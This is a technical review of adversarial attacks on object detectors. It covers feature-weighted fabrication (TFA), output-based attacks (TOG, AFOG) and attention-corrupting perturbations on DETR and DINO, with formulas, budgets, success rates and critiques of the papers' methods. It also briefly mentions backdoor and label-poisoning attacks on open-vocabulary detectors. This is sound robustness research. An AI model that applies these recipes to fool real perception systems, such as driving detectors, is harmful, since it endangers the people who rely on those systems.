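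Wang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, used gradients of this kind to attack classifiers. They argued that when an attack doesn't weight features by importance, much of the change it makes is to features specific to one network. The raw gradient also picks up such features, so they removed random pixels from many copies of the image, computed the gradient for each copy and averaged the results. Averaging should preserve the features of the object itself and cancel out the network-specific ones. The attack uses the averaged gradients as weights, lowering features with positive weights for the correct class and raising those with negative weights.

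Wang and colleagues computed perturbations on one classifier, Inception-v3, and tested them on another, VGG-16. The perturbations succeeded in 71.4 per cent of cases, compared with 38.5 per cent for an attack that maximised the unweighted distance from the original features. Any wrong label counted as success. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) adapts the averaged gradient to targeted attacks on classifiers. It uses separate weights for the chosen and original classes to move the features towards the chosen class and away from the original one.

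### How TFA computes a perturbation

TFA fabricates an object in a detector's output using a guide image and gradient weights. The attacker chooses a guide image that contains the target object, such as a cat, and runs the detector on it. The attacker then records the features vᵢᵍ at one inner layer, where i is the channel and each channel has H × W positions. These features stay fixed for the rest of the attack.

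The next step gives each channel a class weight:

wᵢᶜ = max( (1/HW) Σₘₙ ∂yᵗ/∂vᵢₘₙᵍ , 0 )

The sum runs over all positions (m, n), and yᵗ is the detector's confidence in the target class t on the guided image. This is the Grad-CAM weight with negative values set to 0, so the attack uses only the channels that support "cat".

The class weight is the same at every position, so TFA also needs to know where the cat is. For this it uses the guided features themselves:

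wᵢˢ = max( vᵢᵍ , 0 )

Zhang and colleagues base this spatial weight on the observation that features tend to be much larger over objects than over background. They cite *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014), which found that networks trained only to classify scenes develop inner units that respond to particular objects.

The final weight wᵢ is the product of the two, wᵢᶜ · wᵢˢ. A feature therefore counts only if its channel supports the target class and its value in the guided image is above zero. TFA then measures the weighted distance between the features of the attacked image and those of the guided image:

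L = (1/HW) Σᵢ | wᵢ · (vᵢᵃᵈᵛ − vᵢᵍ) |²

Here vᵢᵃᵈᵛ is channel i of the features that the detector computes from the attacked image. In each round, the attacker computes this loss, follows its gradient back to the pixels and updates the perturbation:

δₜ = Clip( δₜ₋₁ − α · sign(∂L/∂δₜ₋₁), −ε, ε )

After each update, the attacker adds δ to the source image, clips the result to the range 0 to 255 and runs the detector again. Zhang and colleagues used 80 rounds with a budget of 16 and a step α of 1, so a pixel value can reach the edge of its permitted range after 16 rounds, and the remaining rounds correct the pattern. The loss does not use the detector's final output for the attacked image. As with the earlier attacks on classifiers, success depends on the later layers responding to the copied features as they would to a real object.

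Zhang and colleagues do not name the layer they attack, although the work on classifiers had shown that the choice matters. They describe yᵗ as the objectness in one place and as the confidence for the target class in another, but in Faster R-CNN these are different scores from different parts of the network. Their pseudocode for single images adds δ to the attacked image from the previous round, which, taken literally, would let pixel changes accumulate far beyond the budget. The formula in their text adds δ to the source image, so the pseudocode probably contains a misprint.

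TFA also differs from Grad-CAM in how it treats negative weights. As *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) explains, Grad-CAM sums the weighted channels before removing negative values, so a channel that counts against "cat" can cancel the evidence of other channels at the same position. In TFA, such a channel has no influence. If the source image shows a dog where the false cat should appear, channels for the dog's muzzle may well count against "cat", but TFA's loss gives the attacker no reason to lower them. This matters less over bare pavement, where those channels should already be low.

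### A worked example with four features

Suppose a layer has two channels and two positions. In the guided image, channel one has the values (3, 0) and channel two has (0, 2). The cat is at position one, and channel two responds to something in the background at position two. The class weights are 0.5 for channel one and 0 for channel two. In the source image, all four features are currently 1.

| Feature | Guided value | Current value | Weight | Part of weighted loss | Part of unweighted loss |
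|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel one, position one | 3 | 1 | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| Channel one, position two | 0 | 1 | 0.5 × 0 = 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Channel two, position one | 0 | 1 | 0 × 0 = 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Channel two, position two | 2 | 1 | 0 × 2 = 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Total | | | | 4.5 | 3.5 |

The first feature differs from its guided value by 2. Multiplying by the weight of 1.5 gives 3, squaring gives 9, and dividing by the two positions gives 4.5, which is the whole weighted loss. Without weights, the squared differences are 4, 1, 1 and 1, and half their sum is 3.5. Three sevenths of this unweighted loss comes from features unrelated to the cat.

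The update uses only the sign of the gradient, so the direction in which each pixel moves matters, not the totals. For example, raising a pixel that lies closer to position two by one unit might raise channel one by 0.1 at position one and by 0.3 at position two. Under the unweighted loss, the change at position one lowers the loss by about 0.2, but the change at position two raises it by 0.3. The attack therefore lowers the pixel, which weakens the cat feature. The weighted loss counts only the change at position one, which lowers the loss by about 0.45, so the attack raises the pixel and strengthens the cat feature.

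Large guided values dominate the weighted loss because each value appears in both the weight and the difference. If the first guided value were 6 instead of 3, the weight would be 3 and the difference 5, for a loss of 112.5. Doubling one value makes the loss 25 times as large. When a pixel affects several features, the attack will tend to favour the few that were strongest in the guided image. That helps if the detector uses those features to recognise a cat, but a single unusually strong feature could also leave the others with little influence on the attack.

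### Where the false object appears

TFA compares the two feature maps position by position, so the false cat should appear where the real one is in the guided image. If the real cat is in the lower left corner, minimizing the loss pushes the source image towards cat features in that corner only.

Gao and colleagues regard this kind of comparison as a flaw in attacks on classifiers. A cat's position in a picture does not change the picture's class, so matching features position by position wastes part of the perturbation. They replaced the distance with a comparison of the overall distribution of features, which stays the same when features change position. In the ImageNet test from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50, the success rate rose from 1.78 to 6.08 per cent.

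The same constraint is useful for fabrication because the false object needs a location. *Adversarial Attacks against Deep Saliency Models* (2019) shows a similar effect in networks that predict which part of a picture stands out. When the attack moved the internal features towards those of a guide image, the predicted region moved to the place that stood out in the guide. An attacker could presumably move the false cat by shifting the cat within the guide image before computing its features.

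The evidence for TFA's control over location comes from example pictures. Zhang and colleagues count an attack as successful if the detector predicts the target object, and their definition does not mention its position. In one example with Faster R-CNN and a dog as the target, versions of the attack without both sets of weights produced other false objects or put the dog in the wrong place. The full version produced only the dog, in the expected place. A stricter measure would require the false box to overlap the object's box in the guided image by some minimum IoU.

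Where the weights are zero, the features do not affect the loss. In the worked example, channel one at position two could rise from 1 to 5 without changing the loss. The attack therefore does not use its perturbation budget to copy the guided image's background, and it can work on scenes that look nothing like that image. The real objects in the source image may keep their own features.

TFA's loss does not protect the other objects in the image because TFA, unlike TOG, has no list of desired detections. A pixel next to the false cat may also influence the features of a nearby dog. If the detector reports the cat but no longer detects the dog, the measure used by Zhang and colleagues still counts the attack as a success.

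### The contribution of the weights

To find out how much the weights matter, Zhang and colleagues ran TFA with no weights, with each kind alone and with both. They used COCO images and the same eight target classes as in the TOG comparison. On YOLOv5 they halved the budget from 16 to 8, because the full attack succeeds almost every time at 16. The table gives the success rates in per cent.

| Weights | Faster R-CNN, budget 16 | YOLOv5, budget 8 |
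|---|---|---|
| None | 26.3 | 90.9 |
| Class weights only | 32.0 | 94.8 |
| Spatial weights only | 29.0 | 94.0 |
| Both | 42.1 | 96.1 |

On Faster R-CNN, class weights alone add 5.7 percentage points and spatial weights alone add 2.7, but together they add 15.8. This makes sense because with class weights alone, the attack must still match cat-related channels across the whole image, including places where the guided image has no cat. With spatial weights alone, it must match every strong feature in the guided image, such as those of a sofa beside the cat. Multiplying the two weights focuses the attack on the cat's features at the cat's position.

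The gain is uneven across classes. The success rate rises from 15.2 to 48.7 per cent for motorcycles and from 6.7 to 32.3 per cent for teddy bears, but only from 30.0 to 35.9 per cent for cars. Motorcycles and teddy bears account for nearly half of the total gain. Zhang and colleagues used one guided image per class, so these differences may be due as much to the images chosen as to the classes.

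On YOLOv5, the attack succeeds in 90.9 per cent of attempts without weights. The modified TOG attack succeeded in only 0.2 per cent at twice the budget, so most of TFA's advantage over it on this detector comes from attacking features. The weights add only 5.2 points, although they could have added at most 9.1. A test at a budget of 4, where the full attack succeeds in about half of all attempts, would have been a better measure of their contribution.

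The results differ on Faster R-CNN, where the version without weights beats modified TOG by only 9.1 percentage points (26.3 against 17.2 per cent) and the weights contribute more than the move to an inner layer. The benefit of attacking features therefore depends heavily on the detector.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that YOLOv5's features are easier to change. This fits the results, but they don't name the layer they attacked, so another explanation is possible. If that layer is closer to the output in YOLOv5 than in Faster R-CNN, the copied features would pass through fewer layers before becoming a box and a label. In Faster R-CNN, the copied features also have to produce a region proposal before the classifier can label it. Running the attack at several depths in both detectors would help distinguish these explanations.

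### The choice of guided image

The attacker's choice of guided image also affects the success rate. Zhang and colleagues picked one image per class at random for their main experiments, then tried several others against Faster R-CNN on COCO. They found clear differences within each class, with reported success rates for "dog" ranging from 50.4 to 58.7 per cent.

That range does not include their main result for "dog", 46.3 per cent. The later test probably did not use the guided image from the main experiment, or some other setting had changed. If the settings were the same, the true spread is at least 12.4 points, which is more than the 9.2 points that both sets of weights together add for "dog" (from 37.1 to 46.3 per cent). The ablation is still a fair comparison for the image it used, but the weights could have had a larger or smaller effect with another guided image.

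Zhang and colleagues compared the images with the highest and lowest success rates and concluded that a guided image works best if it shows the target object clearly and completely. This is plausible, because a cat half hidden behind a chair would give the attack fewer cat features to copy, but they did not vary visibility while keeping the rest of the image the same. Size and position could also matter, because a large cat gives the attack more positions to change, and a cat in the middle of the guided image will more often overlap a real object in the source image.

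Earlier attacks on classifiers used a rule to choose the image to imitate. For each source image, Inkawhich and colleagues took the picture of the target class whose features were furthest from those of the source. Gao and colleagues objected that this favours pictures in which the object is merely in a different place, such as a dog on the right when the source shows a cat on the left. An attacker using TFA could instead try several guided images on the detector and keep the one that succeeds most often. The main experiments chose the guided image at random, so they probably understate the success rate that a careful attacker would reach on Faster R-CNN.

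## Attacks on the attention of transformer detectors

Papers on attacking detectors use the word "attention" for two things. Sometimes it means weights that an attacker computes to mark important features or pixels, as in TFA, and that exist only in the attacker's calculation. In DETR and its successors, it means self-attention, which the detector itself uses to process an image. An attack can involve either kind of attention without the other.

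### Slots instead of proposals and objectness

DETR has neither the region proposals that DAG and UEA rely on nor the objectness scores that TOG's objectness rule modifies. Each of its slots has one set of class scores, including a score for "no object". A softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1 (Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu, 2024, *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers*). Raising the "cat" score in a slot therefore lowers the probabilities of the other classes, which does not happen in YOLOv3.

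Suppose a slot over bare pavement gives "no object" a probability of 0.97 and "cat" 0.001. To make the two equal, an attacker must raise the raw score for "cat" by ln(0.97/0.001), or about 6.9, relative to the score for "no object". In a slot over a dog, with 0.95 for "dog" and 0.02 for "cat", a relative rise of about 3.9 is enough. Adding an object is still harder than renaming one, but the attacker no longer has to raise objectness and class separately.

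In a comparison in *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* (Yahn, Tekin and colleagues, 2025), DAG and UEA only lower the COCO mAP of DETR-R50 (DETR with a ResNet-50 backbone) from 42.1 to 28.6 and 28.5 respectively, even with 50 rounds and a budget of 16.

Both perturbations came from a surrogate, so those figures do not show that DETR is hard to attack. Nazeri and colleagues computed untargeted perturbations on DETR itself, using small steps like TOG's and a loss on the class scores alone. Ten rounds, with no colour value changing by more than 10, reduced DETR-R50 from 42.0 to 7.0 mAP. They also designed an untargeted attack that sums the losses from every layer of DETR's decoder. It reduced the most accurate of their four DETR models to 3.4 mAP, compared with 6.3 for the simpler attack.

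### AFOG's learned map

AFOG (Attention-Focused Offensive Gradient), the attack that Yahn and colleagues introduce, works on both convolutional and transformer detectors. Two of TOG's authors also worked on AFOG, and like TOG it computes its loss from the detector's boxes and labels. The new part is a map A with one multiplier per pixel:

x′ = Π [ x + A ∘ P ]

P is the perturbation, which starts as random noise, and every multiplier in A starts at 1. In each of ten rounds, the attacker follows the gradient of the loss for both, moving P by its sign and A by a normalised version of it. If P is 5 at some pixel and the multiplier has grown to 1.3, the pixel changes by 6.5. With a multiplier of 0.4, it changes by 2. Π still clips every change to the budget of 8, so the map can bring some pixels closer to that limit and spare others, but it can't exceed it anywhere. (The formulas in the paper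 add the gradient while the pseudocode subtracts it. Only the formulas fit the stated aim of maximising the loss.)

The map concentrates the perturbation only mildly. On DETR-R50, AFOG still changes 97 per cent of the pixels, by about 4.4 on average. Yahn and colleagues ran the attack with and without the map and found that it improved the result by 15.1 per cent on average and by 30.6 per cent at most. If the average applied to DETR-R50, the detector would keep about 4.8 mAP under AFOG without the map, compared with 4.1 with it. Most of the damage therefore comes from attacking the detector's outputs with full access to the model, and the map adds a smaller amount.

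UEA's weights stay fixed, whereas AFOG's map changes from round to round. The map tends to cover the main objects early on and then spread to their surroundings, in one example to the sky above a boat. It can also give high weight to the wrong area. In one failed attack, that area was around a distant person at the left of the picture, where the detector reported many false objects but still detected the main subject.

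### The labels in AFOG's fabrication mode

AFOG has three modes, which differ in the list of detections used in the loss. The general mode pushes the detector's output away from its confident detections on the clean image, without aiming for a particular error. AFOG-V, the vanishing mode, pushes the output towards an empty list. AFOG-F, the fabrication mode, uses the clean-image detections without the usual confidence threshold of 0.5, so the list also includes low-confidence detections. It then sets the confidence of every entry to 1.0 and pushes the output towards this longer list.

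AFOG-F takes both the class and the location of each false object from the detector, so the attacker cannot choose a label. If the detector's best guess for a slot over the pavement is "chair" with a probability of 0.02, the attack's target list includes a chair there with probability 1, and the attack raises the "chair" score in that place. TOG's fabrication, by contrast, does not try to change the class scores of false boxes. An attacker could presumably replace "chair" with "cat" in AFOG-F's list to fabricate objects with a chosen label, but Yahn and colleagues don't report such a test.

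The AFOG paper also reports only mAP, not the number of false objects. AFOG-F leaves DETR-R50 at 9.8 mAP, more than twice what the general mode leaves, probably in part because the detector still finds real objects. In one of the paper's pictures, DETR still finds the person in the centre among the many false boxes.

### Self-attention as a target

In DETR, an encoder processes the backbone's feature map before the decoder fills the slots. The map has one position for every 32 pixels in each direction, so an image of 800 by 1,056 pixels gives 825 positions. From the features at each position, the encoder computes three vectors: a query q, a key k and a value v. It then compares the query at position t with the key at every position s:

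Zₜₛ = qₜ · kₛ / √d  Aₜₛ = softmax(Zₜₛ)  oₜ = Σₛ Aₜₛ vₛ

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors. The softmax turns each row of scores Z into weights A that add up to 1, and the output o is the weighted average of the values. For example, the output at a position on a dog's ear might draw mostly on values from the rest of the dog. Each encoder layer has several heads that do this in parallel.

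Early attacks on self-attention used visible patches. *Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto et al., 2022) designed patches that draw the attention of all queries to a single key under the attacker's control, so that the patch's content displaces that of the real objects. This does not work on newer detectors with deformable attention, where each position attends to only a few points. *Adversarial Attention Deficit* (Alam et al., 2025) attacked these detectors with two patches, one that redirects attention and another that contains the adversarial noise, and reduced average precision on COCO to zero.

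Faint perturbations that target a detector's outputs also disturb its self-attention. Nazeri and colleagues found that the region highlighted around an object in the last encoder layer shrinks under attack. In an example from Yahn and colleagues, a point on an elephant lost its attention connection to the rest of the animal by the eighth round of the attack. Such connections survived in two attacks that failed.

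### Corrupting the scores before the softmax

Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Corrupting Attention*, made this disturbance the goal of the attack. They first run the detector on the clean image, keep all boxes with a confidence above 0.5 and select the encoder positions inside them. For each selected position and each head, they take the row of scores Z and turn it into a corrupted target row Z*, which stays fixed from then on. The attack then minimises

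L = 1/(H·|O|·S) Σₘ Σₜ Σₛ ( Zₜₛ⁽ᵐ⁾(x + δ) − Z*ₜₛ⁽ᵐ⁾ )²

where m runs over the H heads, t over the selected positions O, and s over all S positions. The loss contains no boxes or labels. The budget is 8, the step is 2, and the attack runs for ten rounds, normally on the last encoder layer only.

Jayasundara and colleagues tried four kinds of target. The table shows each applied to a row of four scores, the first of which is the highest, along with DETR-R50's remaining mAP.

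| Target | Scores | Attention weights, per cent | mAP on DETR-R50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean image) | 4, 2, 1, 0 | 83, 11, 4, 2 | 42.1 |
| Dispersion: all scores become 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 0.97 |
| Re-ranking: each score is subtracted from the highest | 0, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 9, 24, 66 | 1.28 |
| Peak suppression: the least-attended position gets the highest score, all others the lowest | 0, 0, 0, 4 | 2, 2, 2, 95 | 2.48 |
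| Permutation: the scores change places at random | 1, 0, 4, 2 | 4, 2, 83, 11 | 2.58 |

Random noise with the same perturbation budget left mAP at 39.9. With a quarter of that budget, the attack still left mAP lower than AFOG did with the full budget.

Comparing scores instead of attention weights makes a large difference. When the loss used the weights after the softmax, dispersion left 7.96 mAP and re-ranking 7.45. Jayasundara and colleagues attribute this to the softmax, which strongly weakens the gradient. The overall size of the gradient should hardly matter, though, because the attack uses only its sign. A more likely reason is that a few heavily attended positions determine the direction of each step when the loss uses weights, whereas all positions contribute when it uses scores. A weight A changes at a rate of A(1 − A) when its score changes, and with 825 positions most weights are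 tiny, so they barely respond.

Jayasundara and colleagues conclude from the four targets that the weakness lies in attention itself. The results fit this but don't isolate attention, because the pixel perturbation passes through the backbone and changes the values v as well as the attention scores. Random noise is a weak control because it is not optimised to change anything. A more direct test would be to run the detector on the attacked image using the clean image's attention weights. Detection would recover if the change in attention was responsible, but not if the damage lay in the features.

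### Deformable attention

DINO, a more accurate successor to DETR, uses deformable attention. For each query, the network predicts the offsets of K sampling points and one weight for each point, with K far smaller than S. The output is

o_q = Σₖ A_qk · x( p_q + Δp_qk )

where x(·) here stands for the features at a location, p_q is the query's reference point and Δp_qk is the offset of point k. The weights still pass through a softmax, so the same four targets apply to rows of length K. The loss does not include the offsets.

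The attacks cut the mAP of DINO with a large Swin backbone (DINO-Swin-L) from 56.8 on clean images to 1.44 with re-ranking, 1.59 with peak suppression, 4.73 with dispersion and 9.22 with permutation. Dispersion, the strongest target on DETR-R50, is only third here, possibly because equal weights do less harm when all the sampling points lie close to the object. The average of four points on a dog still gives features of a dog, but averaging all 825 positions of a DETR image mixes the dog with everything else.

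### Comparison with AFOG

Jayasundara and colleagues compare their 1.44 on DINO-Swin-L with 7.3 for AFOG. Both attacks had a budget of 8 and ten rounds, but the 7.3 comes from AFOG's general mode, and its vanishing mode had already reached 2.4 on the same detector. The next table adds the vanishing mode to their comparison of eight detectors, all of which they attacked using dispersion. All figures are mAP on COCO.

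| Detector | Clean | AFOG, general mode | AFOG-V | Encoder attack, dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR-R50 | 42.1 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 0.97 |
| DETR-R101 | 43.5 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 0.93 |
| DINO-R50 | 49.2 | 5.3 | 1.5 | 4.18 |
| DINO-ConvNeXt | 55.4 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 3.98 |
| DINO-Swin-L | 56.8 | 7.3 | 2.4 | 4.73 |
| DINO-InternImage | 56.9 | 7.3 | 2.8 | 5.75 |
| DINO-FocalNet | 58.5 | 7.3 | 2.5 | 4.12 |
| DINO-EVA | 62.1 | 12.2 | 4.1 | 11.56 |

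On the two DETR models, the encoder attack reduces mAP to less than a quarter of what remains after AFOG's better mode. On all six DINO models, AFOG-V does more damage than dispersion. Re-ranking does more damage than AFOG-V on DINO-Swin-L, the only DINO model for which Jayasundara and colleagues report it. The evidence that attention is a better target than the outputs is therefore strong for DETR's original self-attention but limited for deformable attention.

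### Transfer between DETR and DINO

Jayasundara and colleagues also tested whether perturbations transfer between DETR and DINO. Perturbations computed on DETR-R50 reduced DINO-R50 from 49.2 to 12.19 mAP, compared with 17.81 for AFOG. Those computed on DINO-R50 reduced DETR-R50 from 42.1 to 12.35 mAP, compared with 13.20 for AFOG. The encoder attack has a clear advantage over AFOG only when transferring from DETR to DINO.

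Since both detectors have a ResNet-50 backbone, the transfer may be due as much to similar backbone features as to similar attention. But a shared backbone design does not guarantee strong transfer. When Nazeri and colleagues tested their DETR-R50 perturbations on a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone, the drop in mAP was only 54.8 per cent of the drop on DETR-R50. Repeating the test between DETR-R50 and DINO-Swin-L would help separate the two explanations.

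### Lost detections and chosen labels

Any kind of error lowers mAP, so these collapses do not show that the attacker can choose a label. Yahn and colleagues' pictures include wrong labels that nobody chose. AFOG's general mode makes two DETR models report a large couch in one image and several small cats in another, and it makes DINO-EVA label a couch as a bed. When Chow and colleagues used TOG on five detectors to try to give objects their least likely label, nearly every object lost its correct label, but the chosen label appeared in less than 80 per cent of attempts.

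The encoder attack faces a further obstacle, because attention weights determine only where a position draws its content from, while the values determine the content. Each head outputs an average of values that the image already supplies, so if the photograph contains no cat, changing the weights alone seems unlikely to make the detector label a dog as a cat in particular. The attacker would probably have to steer the values too, for example by making the encoder's output resemble that of a guided image, much as TFA does at an inner layer.

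There appears to be no published attack from 2025 or 2026 that makes a DETR-type or open-vocabulary detector report a chosen label by changing only the input image. Open-vocabulary detectors search for the objects named in a text prompt. Grounding DINO, for example, compares each predicted object with the words of the prompt, so the prompt would also have to contain the attacker's chosen label.

The closest work uses backdoors, which require the attacker to tamper with the detector before anyone uses it. *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning* (Raj and Arora, 2026) adds learned prompt tokens to detectors such as Grounding DINO, so that a small trigger patch in the image makes them mislabel or miss objects. *DETOUR* (2026) includes a form of chosen-label fabrication, in which the detector reports objects of one chosen class where there are none,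 but it does this by poisoning labels during training.

*Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction* (Cai, Tan and Asif, 2023) notes that targeted attacks are often harder than untargeted ones, which may partly explain the gap. The gap is weak evidence that transformer detectors resist targeted attacks, since even the simple change of writing a chosen label into AFOG-F's list seems to be untested.

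## Tests on single images with full access to the detector

The simplest test of a targeted attack uses one image and one detector, with white-box access. Published results from such tests seem to contradict each other. When Chow and colleagues used TOG to give every detected object its least likely label, the mAP of YOLOv3 fell from 83.43 to 1.73 on PASCAL VOC and from 54.89 to 0.90 on COCO, which suggests that mislabelling almost always works. But in the first version of their paper, in 2022, Zhang and colleagues reported that TOG's mislabelling attack on COCO images produced the chosen label in only 15.3 per cent of attempts on Faster R-CNN and 6.5 per cent on YOLOv5. TFA, which fabricates an object instead, succeeded in 42.1 per cent of attempts on Faster R-CNN and 99.8 per cent on YOLOv5.

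Zhang and colleagues concluded that fabricating an object is a better way to produce a chosen label than mislabelling a real one. However, mAP and success rates measure different things, and the attacks being compared differ in both method and goal.

### Wrong labels and chosen labels

A low mAP does not show that the detector assigned the labels the attacker chose. Chow and colleagues found in their other 2020 paper that, with least-likely labels, nearly every object lost its correct label but fewer than 80 per cent received the chosen one. With most-likely labels, only a small share of objects received a wrong label other than the chosen one.

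mAP and the success rate even rank the two versions differently. By success rate, the most-likely version works better. By mAP, the least-likely version looks stronger, leaving YOLOv3 at 0.76 on COCO in this second paper, compared with 5.43 for the most-likely version. One possible reason is that the attack replaces the detector's own label, which may have been wrong to begin with. If the detector takes a dog for a cat and "dog" is its second choice, the most-likely attack corrects the mistake and raises mAP. This would also explain why the gap between the two versions is larger on COCO, where YOLOv3 makes more mistakes on clean images, than on PASCAL VOC (2.80 and 3.15).

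The number of reported objects is better evidence that TOG relabels objects rather than simply disrupting the detector. Chow and colleagues counted detections at many confidence thresholds on YOLOv3, SSD512 and Faster R-CNN. Mislabelling attacks left the count almost the same as on clean images, whereas vanishing attacks lowered it sharply and fabrication attacks raised it.

The collapse in mAP is therefore compatible with a much lower success rate. But it does not explain a rate as low as 6.5 per cent, because other researchers also report far higher success rates for TOG.

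### Differences between the success rates

Cai and colleagues report the clearest independent figures. Their plain TOG baseline relabelled the chosen object in 53.8 per cent of attempts against YOLOv3 and 40.0 per cent against Faster R-CNN, on PASCAL VOC with a perturbation budget of 10. They normally computed each perturbation on an ensemble of detectors by minimising a weighted sum of the detectors' losses. A perturbation optimised for several detectors will probably do less well on each, so these rates may understate TOG's success rate against a single detector.

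The three groups also count successes differently.

| Study | What they count | Condition for success | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chow and colleagues | Every object detected in the clean image | A box with the chosen label overlaps the object | 8 |
| Cai and colleagues | One chosen object per image | A box with the chosen label overlaps the object with an IoU above 0.3 | 10, 20 or 30 |
| Zhang and colleagues | One attempt for each image and target class | The detector reports the target class, with no location specified | 16 |

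Zhang and colleagues' results were lower, even though several of these differences should have raised them. Their condition for success is the loosest of the three. They also allowed TOG twice the budget its designers used, and 80 rounds instead of 10.

Zhang and colleagues divide the number of successes by the number of all attacks and do not say whether these include attacks on images without any detected object. Including such images would lower the success rates, because a mislabelling attack has nothing to relabel in them. The effect is probably small. If a tenth of the images had no detected object, leaving them out would raise the rate on YOLOv5 from 6.5 to 7.2 per cent. The rate would reach the 53.8 per cent that Cai and colleagues found on YOLOv3 only if 88 per cent of the images had no detected object.

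Fabrication raises the opposite problem, that a real object could be counted as a fabricated one. Zhang and colleagues attacked each of 1,000 COCO images once for each of eight target classes, and some of those images must already have contained a car or a dog. If real cars had counted as successes, even a useless attack would have scored well for "car". Modified TOG, their version that fabricates objects, scored 0.0 per cent for "car" on YOLOv5, and 0.1 per cent for "person" in driving scenes, where people are common. Zhang and colleagues must therefore have excluded images that already contained the target class or counted only new objects, unless the attack also erased the real objects, which seems unlikely for an attack that raises detection scores.

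The remaining differences are in the detectors, the classes and the implementation. COCO has four times as many classes as PASCAL VOC, so the chosen label must outscore more alternatives. The detectors also differ, one being YOLOv5 and the other YOLOv3. But the modified version of TOG did far worse on YOLOv5 than a closely related attack on the same images, which suggests a problem with how Zhang and colleagues set TOG up for that detector. The same problem could have lowered the mislabelling rate, which was 6.5 per cent.

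### Mislabelling compared with fabrication

TOG's mislabelling attack and TFA differ in both goal and method. TOG relabels a real object by working on the detector's outputs, while TFA adds a false object by working on its internal features. Modified TOG has the same goal as TFA but works on the outputs, so comparing it with each attack isolates one difference. The table gives success rates on COCO in per cent.

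| Attack | Goal | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOG | Mislabelling | 15.3 | 6.5 |
| Modified TOG | Chosen-label fabrication | 17.2 | 0.2 |
| TFA | Chosen-label fabrication | 42.1 | 99.8 |

Switching from TOG's mislabelling attack to modified TOG changes only the goal, and it adds 1.9 percentage points on Faster R-CNN but loses 6.3 on YOLOv5. Modified TOG and TFA share a goal and differ only in method, yet TFA scores 24.9 and 99.6 points higher, respectively. Nearly all of TFA's advantage over TOG's mislabelling attack therefore comes from how it computes the perturbation. These results give little reason to think that adding a false object is easier than renaming a real one. On YOLOv5, fabrication was harder for the output attack, as one would expect if an empty box needs a large rise in both objectness and class score.

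A full comparison would also need a feature-space attack that mislabels objects. An attacker could try placing the cat in the guided image exactly where the dog stands in the source image. TFA's loss would then strengthen the cat features there but would not penalize the dog features, so the detector might report both animals. Adding a term that penalizes the dog features might let the attack relabel objects about as reliably as TFA fabricates them. If so, the choice between relabelling and fabricating would matter little on YOLOv5.

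The 2024 revision seems to drop the direct comparison between mislabelling and fabrication. Zhang and colleagues instead compare TFA with modified versions of TOG and the context-aware attack, both of which fabricate objects. This is a fairer test of the method. In the revised introduction, they still argue that mislabelling tends to fail when the chosen class looks very different from the object.

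### Similar and dissimilar classes

The 2022 version supports that argument with evidence. Zhang and colleagues broke down the success rate of TOG's mislabelling attack by the object's real class and the target class. The rate was high for similar pairs, such as a car relabelled as a bus, and close to zero for very different ones, such as a car relabelled as a sheep.

A car is easier to relabel as a bus than as a sheep, probably because its "bus" score starts higher. For example, if a detector of YOLOv3's type gives a car a score of 0.1 for "bus" and 0.0001 for "sheep", the raw number behind the "bus" score has to rise by 2.6 to bring that score to 0.6, while the one behind the "sheep" score has to rise by 9.6. Cars and buses also share features such as wheels and windows, so a perturbation can build on what the detector already finds in the image.

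An average over all pairs therefore depends heavily on the list of target classes. Zhang and colleagues used birds, cats, cars, cows, dogs, laptops, motorcycles and teddy bears as targets. Most objects in a kitchen or a street look like none of these, so the average of 15.3 per cent on Faster R-CNN includes many attempts to relabel an object as something dissimilar, such as a car as a sheep. An attacker who wants the detector to report a bus anywhere in the image would relabel a car or a truck, and would probably succeed much more often. The low rates for dissimilar pairs are more relevant if the attacker needs a particular stop sign to be labelled as a particular other object.

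TFA avoids this dependence because it does not need a real object to start from, but its success also varies by class. On Faster R-CNN, the rate ranges from 27.2 per cent for cows to 55.7 per cent for cats. On YOLOv5, cats are the hardest of the eight classes, at 98.4 per cent, and cows reach 100. Since Zhang and colleagues used the same eight classes on both detectors, no class seems inherently easy or hard to fabricate.

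### The effect of the perturbation budget

TFA's main results are for a budget of 16, which allows each colour value to change by about 6 per cent of its full range. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on COCO with smaller and larger budgets. The table gives TFA's success rates in per cent.

| Budget | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8 | 48.3 |
| 8 | 8.0 | 96.1 |
| 12 | 26.6 | 99.6 |
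| 16 | 42.1 | 99.8 |
| 20 | 51.0 | 99.9 |

At a budget of 8, about the same as TOG's, TFA still succeeds in 96.1 per cent of attempts on YOLOv5 but in only 8.0 per cent on Faster R-CNN. Doubling the budget to 16 makes the success rate on Faster R-CNN five times as high, and the rate is still rising at 20. The headline figure of 42.1 per cent therefore depends heavily on the budget chosen, and another equally reasonable budget would have given a very different result.

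Faster R-CNN is the harder detector to attack at every budget in the table. Zhang and colleagues write that it may be more sensitive to the perturbation, but this is true only in the sense that the attack's success rate against it depends more on the budget.

The budget also affects the comparison with mislabelling. Linear interpolation between the results at 8 and 12 gives TFA about 17 per cent on Faster R-CNN at a budget of 10. At the same budget, the TOG baseline of Cai and colleagues relabelled 40.0 per cent of its chosen objects. The ranking of the two attacks on Faster R-CNN could therefore reverse under other conditions, but this doesn't show that mislabelling is easier, because the datasets differ and PASCAL VOC's smaller set of classes probably helped TOG. On YOLOv5, TFA's lead is far too large for the budget to explain.

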